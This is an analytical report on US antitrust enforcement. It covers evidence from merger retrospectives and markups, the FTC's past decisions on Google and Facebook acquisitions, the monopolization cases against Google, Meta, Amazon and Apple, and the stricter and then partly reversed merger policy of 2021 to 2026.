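Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled an agency that makes an imperfect forecast of each merger's effect on prices and demands changes if the expected increase is above a threshold. They estimate that the agencies' actual decisions fit a threshold of 4.8 to 6.3 percent. No official has announced such a number, but the agencies act as if a merger that they expect to raise prices by 3 percent is not worth challenging. That is lenient under a standard meant to protect buyers, although limited budgets and the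 need to persuade a judge could explain it.

If the agencies challenged mergers at a lower expected price increase, prices would be lower and fewer harmful mergers would go through, while the agencies would block hardly any mergers that reduce prices. This is plausible, since an agency that lowered its threshold from 5 percent to 3 would still challenge only mergers it expected to raise prices. However, the agencies would have to bring many more cases.

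In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2023, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated an average price increase of 1.5 percent and a threshold of 8 to 9 percent. They calculated that lowering the threshold to 5 percent would almost triple the number of challenges. That multiple no longer applies, because the newer estimate already puts the threshold close to 5 percent. The size of the revision is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact threshold. In the 2023 version, they also found that the quantity sold fell by a little over 2 percent on average, and by 7.1 percent at the merging companies. Larger falls tended to go with higher prices, fewer stores and discontinued products.

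The agencies might also stop more harmful mergers by choosing their cases better. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, argue that the agencies should screen mergers by how much they raise the HHI, not by its level. They also think the thresholds then in force were probably too lax unless mergers bring substantial cost savings. In packaged goods, prices tended to rise more after mergers that raised the HHI more.

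Economists also use merger simulations, in which they estimate how customers switch between products and calculate the prices the merged company would charge. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with the results of 101 packaged goods mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger price increases than occurred, but they were better than concentration thresholds at identifying the mergers with large price changes.

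### Lawsuits over past conduct

The broadest evidence on conduct comes from *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, in which Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024) collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the DOJ filed from 1971 to 2018. They studied how suits over past conduct affected local industries. If the DOJ sued waste collectors in Louisiana, for example, the study compared waste collection there with waste collection in states without a suit.

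Employment in the affected industries rose by 5.4 percent and business formation by 4.1 percent, and the gains did not fade over an average of 25 years. Total pay rose by more than employment, while sales in dollars hardly changed. Babina and colleagues infer that the industries produced more and charged less. That is the most likely explanation, but they did not observe prices, and a fall in output per worker could also explain the figures.

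The result is not direct evidence about mergers, because the analysis leaves out merger suits, which concern future harm. It also leaves out nationally dominant firms, for which there is no comparable industry in another state. Since the DOJ presumably chose its strongest cases, additional suits might achieve less. Bid rigging was the most common violation, so the study is weaker evidence about monopolization cases.

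### Markups and concentration

Other economists look for the effects of weak enforcement across the whole economy. Kwoka cites a finding by *The Economist* that concentration rose in two-thirds of more than 900 sectors over fifteen years. He also cites figures showing that corporate profits grew from 7–8 percent of GDP to 11–12 percent over thirty years.

A sector is usually much wider than an antitrust market, however. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent grocer, the national HHI is 1,000 and the HHI in each town is 10,000. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales in each, the national HHI rises to 2,750, but the HHI in each town falls to 5,000 and shoppers gain a choice of grocer. Kwoka wrote in 2018 that no study seemed to show falling concentration. In 2021 Lanier Benkard and two co-authors reported that concentration had fallen in narrowly defined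 consumer markets since 1994, although it rose when they combined those markets into broader sectors.

The best-known evidence concerns markups, the ratio of price to marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. In 2020 Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated from company accounts that the average US markup had risen from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The typical company's markup hardly changed, and most of the increase came from companies whose markups were already high. Their formula is

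markup = *θ* × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs),

where *θ* is the percentage by which output grows when a company uses 1 percent more of those inputs. If *θ* is 0.85, a company with sales of $100 and variable costs of $70 has a markup of 1.21, or 21 percent above cost. If its variable costs fall to $53, the markup is 1.60.

Much of the criticism is about measurement. Suppose the company in the example had moved $17 of spending from its factory to marketing and software, leaving its total costs and profit the same. Its accounts would show the $17 as overhead, which the formula leaves out, so the measured markup would still rise from 21 to 60 percent. James Traina found in 2018 that much of the increase disappears if overhead counts as a variable cost. De Loecker and his co-authors regard most overhead as fixed, and point out that profits rose too.

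Company accounts also record sales in dollars, not units, which makes *θ* hard to estimate. Steve Bond and three co-authors argued in 2021 that such data may therefore contain no information about the level of markups. Maarten De Ridder and two co-authors have since shown, using French data that include prices, that the estimated trend in markups can be informative even when the estimated level is wrong.

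Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems, but they disagree about whether markups rose or fell. Paul Grieco and two co-authors (2024) found that carmakers' markups fell substantially between 1980 and 2018. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a study that found cement markups rose over several decades, as more efficient kilns cut production costs. Hendrik Döpper and three co-authors (2025) estimated that markups on packaged goods rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019. Most of that increase came from falling costs, since inflation-adjusted prices rose only slightly. Shoppers had also become less sensitive to price.

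Markups have therefore probably risen in many industries, but that alone does not show that antitrust enforcement failed. A company that cuts its costs and keeps its price the same has a higher markup, but its customers are no worse off, though stronger competition might have forced it to share the savings. Retrospectives are better evidence about merger policy because they isolate the effect of the merger. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce found that mergers raised profit margins without making companies more productive. Their study is the closest link between the two debates in Kwoka's survey.

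### Innovation, free products and young companies

These methods work best for established products with a price. A social network that was free before a merger usually stays free afterward, even if it shows more advertisements or collects more data. Quality and innovation are harder to measure. In a presentation for the American Antitrust Institute, Kwoka counted only fifteen retrospectives, out of about sixty, that examined anything other than price. Even a clear fall in research spending after a merger is hard to interpret, because the company may have ended duplicate work or lost its reason to innovate.

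Small deals are also mostly missing from this evidence. The 2023 version of the packaged goods study included only deals worth more than $280 million, but it cites research on drug companies in which price changes were larger after mergers too small to report under the HSR Act. When a large firm buys a startup that has no customers yet, there are no earlier prices or sales to compare. If the purchase does harm, the loss may be a rival product that never reaches the market, which checkout data and company accounts would not record.

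## Large technology firms: acquisitions let through, then lawsuits, 2007 to 2026

The price studies leave out most of the acquisitions that made Google and Facebook controversial. The FTC reviewed three of the best known of these deals between 2007 and 2014 and challenged none of them. Since 2020 the agencies have brought two monopolization suits against Google and one each against Amazon, Apple and Meta, Facebook's parent company. They won both cases against Google and lost the one against Meta, and no court has ordered a breakup.

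### Four decisions not to sue

Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in April 2007. Google sold advertising, mostly beside search results, while DoubleClick sold software that websites used to choose which advertisement to show in each space. The FTC voted four to one that December to close its investigation. The majority found that the two companies did not compete directly in any market. Google was developing similar software, but the majority thought enough other firms already offered it. It also considered whether Google might use DoubleClick's software to push websites toward its own advertising business, and concluded that websites could switch to another supplier. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented, partly because the deal would combine two large stores of data about what people read and search for.

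The majority's forecast about switching turned out to be wrong. In 2025, federal judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolized the market for this software with the product it had bought from DoubleClick. But she did not find the purchase itself anticompetitive. It had helped Google gain its position, and the unlawful conduct came later.

Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram in 2012 was even harder to judge by the usual methods. Instagram had thirteen employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. The FTC opened an in-depth investigation and closed it in August by a unanimous vote, without publishing its reasons. The British competition authority, which did publish its reasons, saw Instagram as one of several photo apps and doubted that it would soon compete strongly for advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told his finance chief in an email that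 the aim was partly to neutralize a potential competitor. Within an hour he wrote again to say he had not meant that he wanted to stop Instagram from competing.

In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging app with about 450 million users. The FTC let this deal through too, again without explaining why. Its only public statement was a letter reminding the companies to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. The European Commission cleared the deal because it found that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close rivals, that many people used both, and that new messaging apps could grow quickly.

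The fourth decision concerned conduct. In January 2013 the FTC closed a nineteen-month inquiry into complaints that Google placed its own shopping and travel results above those of rival websites. All five commissioners agreed that Google had changed its results page mainly to give users better answers, and that the harm to rivals was a normal by-product of competition. Google promised to let websites keep their reviews and similar content out of its specialized results, and to make it easier for advertisers to run the same campaign on other search engines. FTC staff had recommended suing over several practices, though not the ranking of results, according to an internal memo *The Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2015.

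In the search inquiry, the commissioners treated the quality of a free product as protected by antitrust law, so they could have acted against Google's search engine under the consumer-welfare standard. They closed the case because they thought users had benefited. Their statement did not address Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which the DOJ later challenged successfully.

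### Purchases the agencies did not see

Companies reported those three deals under the HSR Act. In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe acquisitions from 2010 through 2019 that they had not reported under the act. It published the results in 2021 as *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms*.

The companies listed 819 transactions, including purchases of patents and "hiring events", in which they took on a group of another firm's employees. Most of the analysis covers 616 deals worth more than $1 million, or about one a month for each company. Roughly two-thirds cost between $1 million and $25 million. The companies did not have to report 94 deals that were above the reporting threshold of the time, because of an exemption or another condition, such as the size of the firm they were buying. Where the FTC knew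 the age of the acquired firm, about four in ten were less than five years old. More than three-quarters of the deals barred founders or important employees from competing with the buyer for a time.

The FTC did not examine what happened to competition after these deals, so we cannot tell from its figures which purchases were harmful. Many of the acquired firms probably had a useful feature or a good team but no prospect of becoming a serious competitor. The study does show how little the agencies could have noticed at the time. A company that buys a dozen startups a year files no notice for most of them, and outsiders are unlikely to ask which ones might have become rivals.

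### Killer acquisitions

An established company can profit from buying a rival's project just to end it. Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year. A startup is developing a similar drug, which would earn $40 million a year and reduce the older drug's profit to $50 million. Finishing the new drug would cost the equivalent of $20 million a year, so the startup expects to gain $20 million a year and will go ahead.

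If the older company buys the startup and sells both drugs, the drugs might earn $110 million together. The new drug would then add only $10 million, less than the $20 million it costs to finish, so the company will cancel it and keep the $50 million that competition would have taken. Any purchase price between $20 million and $50 million a year leaves both companies better off, but patients lose a cheaper alternative.

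Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). They compared projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs, meaning that both treated the same disease in the same way, with projects that did not. After an acquisition, the rate of further development was 13.4 percent for overlapping projects and 17.5 percent for the others. If buyers canceled some overlapping projects outright and treated the rest normally, it would take a cancellation rate of 23.4 percent to explain the gap, since 76.6 percent of 17.5 is 13.4. Overlapping acquisitions were a little under a quarter of the total, so the low end of their estimate is that 5.3 percent of all drug acquisitions were meant to prevent competition.

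The gap was wider when the buyer faced few competitors and its own patent had many years to run, which is when it has the most profit to protect. A buyer might also cancel an overlapping project because it duplicates work or turns out to be poor, but poor projects would not explain that difference.

The method is difficult to apply to software. Drug projects pass through recorded stages, and a researcher can see which ones treat the same disease. When a software company closes an acquired app, its engineers may have moved the useful part into a larger product. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 acquisitions that the same five technology companies made from 2015 to 2017. The buyers had discontinued most of the acquired products, but Gautier and Lamesch found only one deal that might count as a killer acquisition. This suggests that the companies rarely bought rivals in order to shut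 them down, but the finding depends on recognizing a future rival from what a young company sold when it was bought.

Instagram and WhatsApp both grew enormously under Facebook, so they were not killer acquisitions. The possible harm was that Facebook now owned two networks that might have competed with it. But stopping all such purchases would discourage some new companies, because many founders and investors hope to sell to a larger company.

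### Meta's purchase of Within

The government usually has to rely on the doctrine of potential competition to stop a purchase before a rival has emerged. In one version of the doctrine, a company would have entered a market on its own if it had not bought a firm already there, so the acquisition deprives customers of an additional competitor. In the other, the firms in the market already keep prices down because they fear that the outside company will enter. The Supreme Court accepted the second version in the 1970s but never decided whether the first is valid.

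The FTC tested both in July 2022, when it sued to stop Meta from buying Within, a startup that made the virtual reality fitness app Supernatural. Meta already sold virtual reality headsets and owned Beat Saber, a popular game in which players slash blocks in time to music. The FTC argued that Meta could have built a fitness app itself or turned Beat Saber into one.

Judge Edward Davila refused to halt the deal in January 2023. He accepted that virtual reality fitness apps were a concentrated market and that both versions of the doctrine were valid. But he required the FTC to show a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered on its own, which he took to mean noticeably more than 50 percent. Meta had the money and the engineers, but it lacked trainers, a studio and a firm plan. He also found too little evidence that the existing firms had behaved differently because they feared Meta.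 The FTC dropped the case, and Meta completed the purchase.

The agencies therefore lost the case but gained a ruling that the doctrine is still valid, which had been in doubt. The probability the court required is a problem for them. In *Within* the buyer was the possible entrant, but suppose a court applied the same test to a startup that might challenge the buyer. One startup has a 10 percent chance of becoming a serious rival, and if it succeeds, customers will save $2 billion. Another has a 60 percent chance of saving them $50 million. Letting a dominant firm buy the first would cost customers an expected $200 million, against $30 million for the second, yet only the second would meet the required probability.

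A judge who cared only about consumers could reasonably prefer to multiply the probability by the size of the harm. But nobody can observe the 10 percent or the $2 billion, and a rule based on such numbers would let an agency oppose almost any purchase of a promising startup. The consumer-welfare standard does not settle this disagreement about proof.

The FTC's other large loss concerned a vertical merger. Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed in January 2022 to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. The FTC feared that Microsoft would withhold Activision's *Call of Duty* games from Sony's PlayStation and from rival subscription and streaming services. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused an injunction in July 2023. Microsoft had offered Sony a ten-year contract and signed others with Nintendo and several streaming services, and it would have lost a lot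 of money by giving up sales to PlayStation owners. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2025, and the FTC then dropped the case. Its theory of harm to buyers was conventional, but it had too little evidence that Microsoft would withhold the games.

### The Meta monopolization case

The agencies brought five large monopolization cases, beginning in the first Trump administration and continuing under President Biden.

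| Defendant | Filed | Alleged monopoly | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2020 | Search engines and search text ads | Liable; both sides appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | "Personal social networking" | Meta won; FTC appealed |
| Google | January 2023 | Tools for selling ads on websites | Liable; judge refused a breakup |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Online superstores and services for their sellers | Awaiting trial |
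| Apple | March 2024 | Smartphones | Awaiting trial |

In its suit against Meta, the FTC sought to undo the decisions of 2012 and 2014. It claimed that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe competed only with one another, and that Meta had kept its monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Suing under Section 2 had one advantage over merger law. The D.C. Circuit held in its 2001 ruling against Microsoft that the government need only prove that excluding a young rival could reasonably have helped to preserve the monopoly, not that the rival would have succeeded. But the government must also prove that the monopoly exists.

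The FTC sued Meta under a provision that allows injunctions only against conduct that breaks the law now or is about to, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. Judge James Boasberg therefore required the agency to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial. He ruled against the FTC on November 18, 2025, and according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the ruling did not depend on whether Meta had held monopoly power when it made the purchases. In a passage quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, Boasberg accepted that the narrow market the FTC defined may have existed when the agency approved the two deals.

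By 2025 it no longer did, in his view. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case reports that Americans by then spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on short videos by strangers, chosen by an AI system. TikTok and YouTube offer much the same thing. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by 2025.

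Both sides' economists also studied what people did when an app disappeared or became less attractive, using a 2021 outage of Meta's apps, a 2018 outage of YouTube, India's ban on TikTok, and an experiment with payments to users. Boasberg concluded that people readily moved between the four large apps. Once he counted TikTok and YouTube, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

The FTC answered by invoking what economists call the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about food wrapping. A monopolist raises its price until further increases would drive customers away, so at the price it already charges, poor substitutes look like real competitors. Meta charges users nothing, but it could do the equivalent by showing more advertisements. The argument is sound in principle, and it makes evidence of switching less conclusive than it looks. But to use it, the FTC needed good evidence that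 Meta's apps were already worse than they would have been under competition. Boasberg considered Meta's profits, the number of advertisements, users' satisfaction and Meta's spending on features for friends, and found that none of them proved monopoly power.

The FTC lost on market definition and on timing. Thirteen years passed between the purchase of Instagram and the ruling, and if users lost a competing network during the first half of that period, the ruling does not measure their loss. (Almost all the states had brought a parallel suit in 2020, and the courts dismissed it because they had waited too long.)

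The FTC filed its appeal in the Meta case on January 20, 2026 (Goodwin, *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update*, 2026). In August, Meta again stressed how few posts in its feeds come from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

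### Google search: a monopoly in a free product

Google lost its case even though its search engine is also free. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had unlawfully kept its monopolies in general search and search text ads through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021. In 2022, Apple received an estimated $20 billion for making Google the default search engine in its Safari browser.

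The contracts harmed competition because most people keep the search engine that comes with their device, and half of all American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Each search adds data about which results people click, and Google used the data to improve its results. Rivals received too few searches to catch up, so investors and potential entrants stayed away. Google's share rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, and reached nearly 95 percent on mobile phones.

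Two findings made it easier to apply existing law to a free product. First, advertisers did pay. Trial slides in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote Mehta's conclusions that Google had charged them more than the competitive price and had given them less information and control. Second, Mehta treated quality as one of the ways search engines compete. Google had found in a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse.

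The American Action Forum's *DOJ's Google Search Case* concludes that Congress need not change the law for enforcers to act against online firms that harm consumers. The ruling supports that view, at least for companies that advertisers pay. The law would be harder to apply to a free product with no paying customers.

Google has appealed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The argument has some force, because Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. The government answers that Google is better partly because its contracts kept the data from everyone else.

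### What Google must do, and the effect of generative AI

The DOJ and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for distribution and share its data. They also wanted to be able to force a sale of the Android operating system later. In the search case's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued on September 2, he barred Google from making exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome or its AI app Gemini, and from tying a default payment to a commitment of more than a year. Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on users' behavior, and supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

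Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints. He also refused to ban the payments, though he agreed that they discouraged phone makers and browser developers from trying anything else. He reasoned that many would keep Google as the default anyway, saving Google tens of billions of dollars, and that those that switched would probably earn less. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the court that losing the money might put Firefox out of business, and phone companies predicted higher prices. An economic study had estimated that making Microsoft's Bing the default on desktop browsers would cut Google's share but leave users much worse off, because many who preferred Google would not bother to change back.

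The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, did not dispute that consumers might lose at first, but expected them to gain later from more choice. She could not say how long that would take. Mehta used consumer welfare, the standard that had helped the government prove its case, as a reason to limit the remedy. Both sides claimed to be protecting consumers, and he decided for Google on this point because the short-term losses were easier to foresee than the long-term gains. He said he was prepared to reconsider if competition did not recover.

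Generative AI influenced the remedy in two opposite directions. At the first trial, in 2023, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in 2025, the first witness did, and Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Google objected that chatbots had not been part of the case, but Mehta relied on the earlier Microsoft remedy, which had covered newer products that could do a similar job and might weaken the monopoly. He rewrote the definition of a qualified competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could obtain Google's data. He also included Gemini in the ban on exclusive contracts to stop Google from extending its power into AI.

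But he also cited AI as a reason for restraint. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might compete with Google for default positions, so he thought a payment ban was less necessary than it would have been a year earlier. He was relying on future competition, since by his own account no rival had yet taken share from Google and chatbots were not close to replacing search engines.

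The government and the states have appealed. In July 2026 they asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the DOJ and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9. The parties are still arguing about how to carry out the judgment, and Google complains that enforcers want more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

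### Google's advertising tools

The second Google case concerned the advertising business that began with DoubleClick. When someone opens a web page, software called a publisher ad server chooses an ad for each space, often by requesting bids from an exchange, which auctions the space to advertisers in a fraction of a second. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. According to a Department of Justice court filing, Judge Brinkema found on April 17, 2025, that Google had monopolized both markets and unlawfully tied the two products. A website that wanted AdX's real-time bids had to use DFP, so rival ad servers could hardly compete for that website's business. The victims included news publishers, who paid higher fees and lost control over how they priced their ad space.

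The DOJ asked for the sale of AdX and for changes that would eventually separate DFP from Google. Brinkema rejected these structural remedies on September 2, 2026, and gave the parties 30 days to submit a final judgment, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). In her full opinion, which became public two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

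Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertisements, and send AdX bids to competing ad servers. It must also share data and stop its AdWords buying tool from favoring Google's exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and noted that Brinkema had rejected Google's claim that such a case should not aim to end a monopoly.

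The reason for letting Google keep Chrome did not apply to AdX and DFP, because Google had used those products to break the law. Brinkema relied more on practical objections to a sale. The government had no committed buyer, and during the hearings she had remarked that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, as Digiday reported. A sale would take years, especially with appeals, in a market that was changing quickly. She also thought that AI might threaten the growth of display advertising on websites, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026).

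Montoya objects that interested buyers had testified but could not commit before examining the business, as is normal in any acquisition. The government had also presented evidence that Google replaced each practice its customers disliked with a new one that had the same effect. If that is right, a list of forbidden practices will need constant supervision, but the order lasts only six of the fifteen years the government wanted. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains more broadly that two judges found Google had broken the law and then left it with the means to do so again.

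The criticism is more persuasive for advertising tools than for search. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court doubted that judges could supervise the terms on which a monopolist deals with its rivals. A sale would have avoided much of that supervision, but both judges chose to supervise for years with the help of technical committees. Their choice reflects caution about large remedies more than any view of whom antitrust should protect.

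After the ruling, the agencies were "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The DOJ left open whether it would appeal, Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### Amazon and Apple

The FTC and 17 states accuse Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. Suppose a seller pays $8 in fees on a pan that costs $20 on Amazon, and could make the same profit by charging $14 on its own website. If it charges $14 there, Amazon may make the pan harder to find, so the seller charges $20 in both places. Shoppers who never use Amazon then pay more because of Amazon's fees. The FTC also claims that sellers must in practice buy Amazon's warehousing and delivery services to qualify for its Prime program. Amazon replies that it only declines to feature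 bad prices, and that its customers want fast delivery.

Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon. She had become known for a 2017 article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, which argued that the consumer-welfare standard could not deal with the company. Yet the complaint largely alleges higher prices and worse quality, which are harms under that standard, so Bork's followers would have to dispute it on the facts. A judge allowed most of the suit to proceed in 2024.

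In its lawsuit against Apple, the DOJ alleges that the company made it harder to leave the iPhone by limiting messaging with other phones, rival smartwatches, digital wallets, game-streaming services and apps that would work the same way on any device. Apple argues that its rules protect privacy and security, and that under *Trinko* it need not share its technology with competitors. In June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, treating the alleged restrictions on developers as more than a simple refusal to deal. At trial the DOJ will have to show that the restrictions kept buyers from switching, and the court will have to decide how much of the iPhone's appeal depends on them.

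## From 2021 to 2026: a stricter merger policy and its partial reversal

The FTC's failed challenges to the Within and Activision deals were part of a wider attempt to make harmful mergers harder to complete. Lina Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021. The next month, President Biden signed an executive order urging the agencies to enforce antitrust law vigorously and to consider rewriting their merger guidelines. Jonathan Kanter, another critic of lenient enforcement, took over the Antitrust Division that November. The second Trump administration has reversed much of Khan and Kanter's approach to settlements and procedure but kept their merger guidelines.

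Some of the changes made even harmless deals slower or riskier. In February 2021 the agencies stopped letting companies close deals before the waiting period ended, and they did not resume the practice until February 2025, according to the American Action Forum. They granted 1,107 requests to close early in fiscal 2019 and three in fiscal 2024. From October 2021, companies that settled a merger case with the FTC also needed its approval before making another acquisition in the same market, according to Jenner & Block's *FTC Reverses Quarter-Century of Enforcement Policy*.

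The agencies' biggest change was to largely stop settling. Khan said she would put the FTC's resources into litigation, and DOJ leaders argued that remedies short of blocking a deal "too often miss the mark", as Greenberg Traurig (2025) recounts. They worried that the buyer of a few divested factories or shops might be a weak competitor. Kwoka's finding that prices rose even after divestitures supported this concern, though it came from very few cases. Outside litigation, the DOJ accepted no settlements and the FTC accepted hardly any, according to Wachtell Lipton (2025).

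### The 2023 guidelines

In December 2023 the agencies returned to the HHI thresholds used before 2010, so the example merger, which raises the index by 150 points to 2,000, is again presumed harmful.

The agencies also added the test based on a market share above 30 percent, which applies at any HHI level if the merger raises the HHI by more than 100. Suppose a firm with 30 percent of the market buys one with 2 percent, and 68 other firms have 1 percent each. The HHI rises by 120 to 1,092, and the agencies still presume the deal unlawful. The example merger does not meet this test because the merged firm would have 17.5 percent of the market.

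Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, doubts that the lower thresholds will change much, because data on past enforcement suggest that the agencies seldom challenge mergers so close to them. Shapiro, who helped write the 2010 guidelines, welcomes the emphasis on the word "may" in Section 7, since some judges had demanded proof that a merger would do harm. He also approves of the guidance on buying a possible future competitor, under which staff ask whether that company has the means and the incentive to enter the market. But the agencies did not say whether their "reasonable probability" of entry is as high as the probability the court required in *Within*.

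Shapiro's main objection is that the agencies gave less prominence to the 1982 price-increase test for defining markets. Merging companies usually argue for a wide market, in which their shares look small, and the test is the government's best answer. If judges take it less seriously, the government may lose cases it should win, even with lower thresholds.

Judges have rarely had to choose between the old thresholds and the new ones, because most of the mergers that reach court exceed both. In October 2024, a federal judge in New York blocked one such merger, the fashion company Tapestry's purchase of its rival Capri. The DOJ relied on the 2023 guidelines in January 2025 when it sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks. The case settled, and the judge who reviewed the settlement thought the government might have lost at trial because the companies' market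 shares were relatively low. A challenge to the example merger would probably meet the same difficulty, since the guidelines do not change how little evidence the companies might need to rebut the government's case under *Baker Hughes*.

### Fewer challenges per reported deal

Quillian and Rutherford (2025) compared the policy with its results in *Biden-Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution*. Both are lawyers at Covington, a firm that represents companies, and Quillian used to work at the FTC. For each fiscal year, they added up merger lawsuits, settlements reached before a lawsuit, and deals that companies dropped or restructured during an investigation, then divided the total by the number of reported deals. The rate was 1.55 percent or less in every year from 2021 to 2024. In the previous two decades, it had been that low only in 2005 and 2007.

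The lowest rate, 0.91 percent in fiscal 2021, is weak evidence about Biden's policy. Companies reported 3,520 deals that year, more than twice as many as the year before, so the rate works out to about 32 challenges. The same number would have been 2 percent of the previous year's filings. The fiscal year also began in October 2020, under President Trump, and was two-thirds over when Khan arrived. For fiscal 2024, the FTC later reported 32 actions on 2,031 deals, or 1.58 percent, slightly above Quillian and Rutherford's range.

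The rate also leaves out deals that companies never proposed, as Quillian and Rutherford acknowledge, so it can fall because a stricter policy has deterred harmful ones. Counts of abandoned deals are limited evidence of this, because companies had already announced or reported those deals, and many of them are in the enforcement rate. Wachtell Lipton reports that companies abandoned 43 deals under FTC review during Khan's tenure, 30 of them before the investigation ended, and that the DOJ counted another 26. Companies kept proposing mergers in general, and fiscal 2021 and 2022 had the most filings of the decade. It is unknown whether companies gave up the most harmful mergers in particular.

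Despite the refusal to settle, the agencies filed only slightly more suits to block mergers under Biden (29) than in Trump's first term (27). The DOJ filed none between April 2023 and October 2024. The government won 74 percent of the time, counting deals that companies dropped or settled after a suit as wins, which was a lower rate than under the three previous administrations. It won seven of the 14 cases in which a judge had issued an opinion by February 2025. The FTC won one of the first four such cases it filed and four of the next five.

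William Kovacic, the former FTC chairman, told Insurance Journal (2022) that the DOJ was "having a bumpy time in the courts" because judges did not share its distrust of settlements. An agency that takes on harder cases would also be expected to win fewer of them, so a lower win rate does not prove the policy was a mistake. However, each trial occupies staff who could have negotiated several settlements, which probably helps explain why there were fewer challenges overall.

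### The notification form

In October 2024 all five FTC commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump later made chairman, voted for a new HSR form. It required companies to explain why they were merging, who owned them and where their businesses overlapped. The agencies estimated that the average time to prepare a filing would rise from 37 hours to 105, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. Many companies hurried to file before the form took effect in February 2025. The agencies received notice of 213 deals that month and only 75 in March.

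The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on February 12, 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the form. According to Goodwin, the court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the extra work. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the FTC's appeal.

A&O Shearman notes that the longer form did not lead to more in-depth investigations. The agencies issued second requests for 2.1 percent of deals in fiscal 2025, about the usual share. That is weak evidence of the form's effect, because the form was in use for less than eight months of the year and better information can also help staff dismiss harmless deals quickly. The agencies still consider the old form inadequate. In March 2026 they asked for comments on a possible replacement, including on how to handle "acquihires" that companies may have designed to avoid reporting, according to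 Mondaq.

### Settlements return

Ferguson told FTC staff in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines would remain in force, reasoning that businesses need rules that do not change with every election. His policy on settlements was quite different from Khan's. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* and A&O Shearman's comparison with the year before show the effect.

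| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deals | 2,031 | 2,006 |
| Second requests | 59 | 41 |
| Merger enforcement actions | 32 | 18 |
| – lawsuits | 6 | 5 |
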